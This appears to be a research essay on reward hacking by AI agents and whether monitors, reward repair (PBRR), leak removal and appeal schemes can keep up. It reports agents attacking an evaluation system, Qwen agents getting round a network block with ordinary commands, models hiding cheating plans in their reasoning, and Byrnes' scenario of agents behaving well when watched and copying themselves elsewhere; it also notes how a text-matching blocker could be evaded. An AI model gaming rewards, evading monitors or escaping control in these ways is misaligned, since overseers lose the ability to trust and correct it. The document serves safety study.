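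The incident is strong evidence that capable agents will go to great lengths to obtain a score when honest work can't earn it. It is much weaker evidence about tasks that agents can complete. The ExploitGym tasks already involved attacking software, which may have made attacking other systems seem a smaller step, and METR had no comparison group of weaker models or of agents with only solvable tasks. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that, apart from the removals the report notes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

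The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained the data. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the simple cheat they found in the first few hours would have worked. Because their tasks had no honest solution, this belief led them to attack the evaluation process itself instead of returning to the task.

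## Can the reward be repaired as fast as the agent finds flaws?

Many exploits are easy to remove once someone notices them. Designers can hide the answer file, make the tests read-only or delete the targets from the lagoon. A reward function therefore doesn't have to be right at the start, as long as its designers correct it before each new exploit takes hold. The intended task would then be stable because of continual repair, and the speed of repair would matter as much as the quality of any single fix.

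### The reward function as an agent

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a static reward function can't respond when a potentially powerful agent tries to exploit it. They suggested turning the reward function into an agent too, which could explore the environment for situations that the trained agent rates highly but a person would rate badly. They compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. They said the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they did not explain.

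They also proposed trip wires, which are flaws that designers plant on purpose and then monitor. If an agent exploits one, the designers can detect it and stop the agent. A capable agent might recognise the trip wire and exploit a less obvious flaw instead. Both proposals were preliminary, and the paper tested neither.

### How often designers have to look

Whether repair can keep up depends on how fast an exploit spreads and how fast developers find it. Suppose the coding agent uses an exploit in one attempt in a thousand, and the exploit earns 0.2 more reward than honest work. Under the natural gradient, the odds of using it grow about 7.4-fold every ten units of training time. The developers read 100 random attempts now and another 100 after every ten units.

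| Review | Attempts that use the exploit | Chance of catching it, if reviewers recognise every use | Chance of catching it, if they recognise one use in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 52% | 7% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 4 | 29% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Poor reviewers catch the exploit only about one review later than perfect ones, because the exploit is several times more common by then. Slow reviewers do much worse. If extra computing power allows 50 units of training between reviews instead of ten, the exploit grows from 0.1% of attempts to 96% by the next review. Reviews therefore have to speed up along with training. Catching an exploit early also makes the repair work better, since an agent that already cheats almost every time may take very long to return to honest work after the flaw is fixed.

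### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated part of this process. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the designers' proxy reward and adds a correction g, which a neural network learns from people's judgments. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

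1. Train an agent on the proxy reward plus the current correction.
2. Collect attempts by this agent and by a reference policy, such as a simple rule of thumb or an older system.
3. Ask people to compare pairs of attempts, one from each policy.
4. Adjust g to fit all the comparisons collected so far, then start again.

The comparisons alone don't determine g. Suppose that in the boat race, circling the lagoon scores 1.2 and racing scores 1.0, and a person prefers the race. PBRR assumes that people prefer attempt A to attempt B with probability

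1/(1 + e^(B − A)),

where A and B stand for the returns of the two attempts. The proxy therefore predicts that people would choose racing 45% of the time. For a prediction of 95%, racing has to score 2.94 more than circling. The network could add 3.14 to racing, subtract 3.14 from circling, or do some of each.

PBRR tends to repair the proxy reward by lowering the reward for the attempt people rejected rather than raising it for the one they preferred. Where the proxy ranked a pair of attempts wrongly, the training objective penalises any correction to the preferred attempt, so the correction goes to the other one. Where the proxy ranked the pair correctly, the objective penalises any correction to either attempt. Adding reward to the preferred attempt would be risky because the reference policy is often mediocre, and its mistakes would gain reward along with its good choices. When the researchers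 removed the two penalties, the repaired reward started to favour those mistakes.

Subtraction suits a proxy that gives too much reward, and the researchers think most known cases of reward hacking involve such proxies. The penalties shrink over successive rounds, so PBRR can still correct a proxy that gives too little.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved two guarantees, one of which covers a variant that sometimes explores more widely than comparisons with the reference policy allow. For this variant, they showed that if the true return is a weighted sum of known features of an attempt, the total reward lost during learning grows with roughly the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. They didn't run this variant because its calculations are intractable in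 complex environments.

The other guarantee covers the simpler version they did run. If a round of repair leaves the best policy under the repaired reward unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy by the true reward. Roughly, if the reference policy had been better, people's comparisons would have changed the reward and therefore the best policy. This result requires strong assumptions, for example that people's comparisons contain no errors and include every pair of attempts the two policies can produce. It doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. It also covers only these two policies, so a third policy that neither people nor the agent has tried could still exploit the repaired reward.

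Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used, and in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes and visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered. A program stood in for people and compared attempts by their true reward, with some random error. After two repairs, PBRR earned substantially more true reward than every rival method in three of the four environments and matched the best rival in traffic. The rivals included learning a reward from scratch and penalizing the agent for departing from the reference policy. PBRR's agents outperformed the reference policy in all four environments, and the method did at least as well as its rivals even when the reference policy was random. Each result averages three training runs.

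The researchers also trained for longer on the finished reward to check whether the repairs would last. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, performance stayed the same or improved. In the glucose simulator it eventually got worse, so the repaired reward still had a flaw that the agent could find with further training.

### Leaks in coding tasks

Developers of large coding models already repair their rewards during training. The Qwen team at Alibaba builds training tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share projects and record every change to them. In each task, an agent gets a project as it was before its programmers fixed a bug, and has to fix the same bug. Tests determine the reward. The original fix may still be in the project's recorded history, where the agent can copy it.

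According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team removed the project's links to its online copy, along with other labels that could lead to the fix. In the later stages of training, agents found new routes by reconnecting projects to GitHub or downloading the history again with ordinary commands. The team believed nobody had reported this behaviour before.

Cutting off the internet would have stopped the hacking, but agents need a connection to install software and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a networking keyword, and told the agent that this was prohibited. After improving the blocker, the team read through attempts and concluded that the hacking was effectively gone. During training with the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns, which the team took as a sign that the model was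 learning to handle long tasks.

Reading attempts by hand gives reasonable evidence that the known workarounds had stopped, but it could easily miss an unfamiliar one. The rule also depends on the text of a command, so it presumably wouldn't stop an agent from writing a script that assembles the link from pieces.

*Maco-RL* (2026) also describes agents that took fixes from a project's history, copied finished code from a build folder and recovered it from a duplicate source directory. The developers deleted these copies and protected the test files from tampering. If teams shared a list of such leaks, they would not each have to find them again, but every new environment may contain a copy that nobody has thought of.

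### A monitor that learns new exploits

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later paper by the Qwen team, examines how a model behaved in tasks that already had these protections. The model passed 60% of its attempts, and the pass rate varied with the kind of suspicious behaviour.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21% | 57% |
| Fitting the program to the visible tests | 30% | 52% |
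| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 4% | 47% |
| Tampering with the scoring software | 8% | 41% |
| Looking up the fix online | 7% | 62% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4% | 72% |

The team concluded that its repairs had reduced the advantage of the known leaks, but that agents still gained by looking for the answer. The figures support this only weakly, because agents tend to cheat more on harder tasks, so a low pass rate may reflect how hard the tasks are and not the value of the exploit. Still, agents searched the history in a fifth of their attempts after the team had removed the later changes from it.

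The team then added a monitor to training. It checks a record of each attempt, including the commands, internet connections and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. An AI reviewer regularly reads a sample of recent attempts, concentrating on those that passed or triggered the monitor. If a new shortcut keeps recurring, the team adds it to the list. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

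| Attempts | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with nothing suspicious found | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model passed fewer attempts, but it solved 50% more problems without a detected shortcut. Without a monitor, the number of such solutions fell sharply late in training, even though the overall pass rate could stay high. This is the familiar pattern in which the proxy reward stays high while the true reward collapses.

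However, the same monitor supplied both the penalties and the measurements, so an exploit it missed would count as a clean success. If the unmonitored model had no undetected exploits, about a third of the monitored model's clean successes would have to be undetected exploits to cancel the whole gain. That seems unlikely, but only a separate check could rule it out. I think the result is good evidence that frequent repair suppresses the exploits people know how to look for, but much weaker evidence that it suppresses others.

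### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes catch a plan to cheat by reading that reasoning. But in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that training models with a penalty for visible reasoning about hacking led them to hide it.

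Penalizing an agent for writing down a plan to cheat can train it to cheat silently. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 on average, a reliable exploit earns 1, and a monitor deducts 1 whenever it detects a written plan to cheat. An agent that uses the exploit earns 0 if it writes down its plan and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore favours silent cheating over honest work, and the developers lose the evidence they would have used to find the flaw. Penalizing actions is safer in this respect, because an agent can cheat without writing down a plan but can't download a solution without running a command to do so.

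Models may disguise their reasoning even when they aren't rewarded for concealment. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all four models tested learned to hack during reinforcement learning. Instructions not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it, and in their written reasoning the models often described the hack as a precaution against hacking. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, did this even though it could still identify the same tricks as reward hacks when asked. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed the cheating in the code.

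These results suggest using a model's reasoning to find flaws in the verifier, then repairing the verifier without basing the reward on that reasoning.

### Unequal information

A verifier that trains against the agent would benefit from the same growth in computing power, but it would still have too little information about what people want. It can get that information only from people, who have time to judge a tiny fraction of the agent's attempts, whereas the agent gets evidence of what the verifier rewards from every attempt. If people check 1,000 attempts at random, they have about a 5% chance of missing an exploit that appears in 0.3% of attempts. Over a million attempts, the agent would be rewarded for that exploit about 3,000 times.

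Competition between agent and verifier doesn't supply the missing judgments about what counts as cheating. A network that detects fake images can always compare them with real ones, but a verifier that meets a new kind of behaviour has no such reference, and people may disagree about whether the behaviour is cheating. The agent and the verifier could settle on tests that the agent passes honestly but that leave out part of what people asked for. The verifier could also learn to reject good work by reading the instructions in far-fetched ways, which would make honest success rarer and cheating more attractive.

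The strength of this argument depends on how far each human judgment generalises. When a person marks one edited test file as cheating, a model that learns the reason can rule out thousands of similar edits. Some failures also occur even when people already have the relevant knowledge. It was already clear that attacking Hugging Face was wrong, but nothing in the evaluation applied that knowledge in time to stop the agents.

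### Patching an agent that expects patches

Byrnes objects to relying on repair, however well informed. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he describes how programmers usually debug an agent. They train it and watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. He considers this a great approach for now and expects it to keep working for a while.

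He argues that the patching loop will eventually fail irreversibly, once agents can plan well enough in the real world to prepare for obstacles. A capable agent that wants something its programmers don't want would expect them to switch it off or edit it, and would prepare for that. It might behave well while they were watching, gather resources, and copy itself to computers they don't control. Because the loop works well until then, a long record of successful patches would give little warning.

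The argument applies only to an agent that has a wrong goal extending beyond the current task, understands how its programmers will react, and has the means to hide or escape. Byrnes has in mind future agents that learn mainly from their own experience. He thinks today's language models are less likely to be hiding callous motives, because they learn most of their habits from human writing.

The Qwen agents got around a block, but they used ordinary commands in logs that the developers could read, and the developers responded. Disguised reasoning is closer to what Byrnes fears, because it makes it harder for programmers to see what the agent is doing. PBRR also depends on people seeing what the agent does. Its comparisons use attempts by the agent under repair, so an agent that behaved well whenever people were comparing its attempts would give them nothing to correct.

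### Is checking easier than producing?

A common reply to the worry about information is that judging work tends to be easier than producing it. Anyone can see that a program crashes, even if they couldn't have written it. If a verifier is as able as the agent and has the easier job, it might keep up with the agent indefinitely.

The Qwen team thinks this advantage is disappearing for coding agents, and offers some evidence. It collected up to four attempts at each of 104 large programming projects, asked an AI evaluator to pick the best, and checked the picks against each project's own tests. Improved instructions raised the evaluator's success rate from 58% to 67%, but still more detailed ones lowered it to 60%. During this work, the team found evaluators that judged code without running it, fixed bugs before grading the program, or made excuses for failed tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best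 of the four models in a later comparison, at 70%. Random choice among four candidates would succeed about a quarter of the time, so these evaluators are useful, but they still make many mistakes that an agent in training could exploit.

A verifier can do better by examining the work differently. When a judge scored websites from their code and screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. *The Verification Horizon* reports that training with a judge that clicked through the pages in a browser avoided this and produced better models.

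Verifiers can also keep a record of every exploit anyone has caught, while the agent carries over from earlier attempts only what training has left in its network. The agent then needs an exploit that isn't in the record. The Qwen monitor tests this idea, with the results and uncertainty described earlier. Amodei and colleagues imagined going further, with a verifier that trains continuously against the agent, which the Qwen team still lists as future work.

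### Letting agents report an impossible task

Designers can also repair the task instead of the verifier. Impossible tasks, which leave cheating as the only way to earn reward, are common in training data. The Qwen team found instructions that relied on private Slack discussions and tests that expected a typing error in the output. Such defects were much more common in tasks that no attempt had solved. The team used an AI judge to filter out defective tasks before training, and the resulting model did better on two benchmarks and about the same on a third. The judge found it much harder to check whether the tests matched the instructions than whether the instructions were clear, so some impossible tasks will get through.

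Agents could report these remaining tasks if they were allowed to appeal. An agent might point out that a file is missing, which a separate judge can easily check. Suppose passing the verifier earns 1, a successful appeal earns 0.5, and the judge accepts 95% of appeals against impossible tasks and 5% of appeals against possible ones. On an impossible task, an appeal is worth 0.475 on average, so cheating is better only if the agent has more than a 47.5% chance of fooling the verifier. If a failed attempt to cheat also loses 1, that threshold rises to about 74%. On a possible task, an appeal is worth only 0.025, so an honest attempt is better if it has more than a 2.5% chance of success.

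All of this depends on the judge, which is another verifier. If an agent learned to win 60% of its appeals whether or not the task was possible, its expected reward for appealing would be 0.3, and it would give up on any task it thought it had less than a 30% chance of completing.

Developers could discourage false appeals by having the agent state the probability p that its appeal will succeed, then deducting (1 − p)² from its reward if the appeal succeeds and p² if it fails. An agent whose true chance is 30% loses 0.21 on average if it reports 30%, and 0.57 if it claims 90%, so it does better to report its true estimate. But an agent that never appeals loses nothing under this rule, so developers would also have to plant tasks they know to be impossible and penalise the agent for not reporting them, or ask for its estimate at random moments.

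These scoring schemes remain proposals, but *ImpossibleBench* tested the option of asking for human help, and GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they had it. They earned nothing for asking, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would teach agents to ask for help on tasks that are merely hard.
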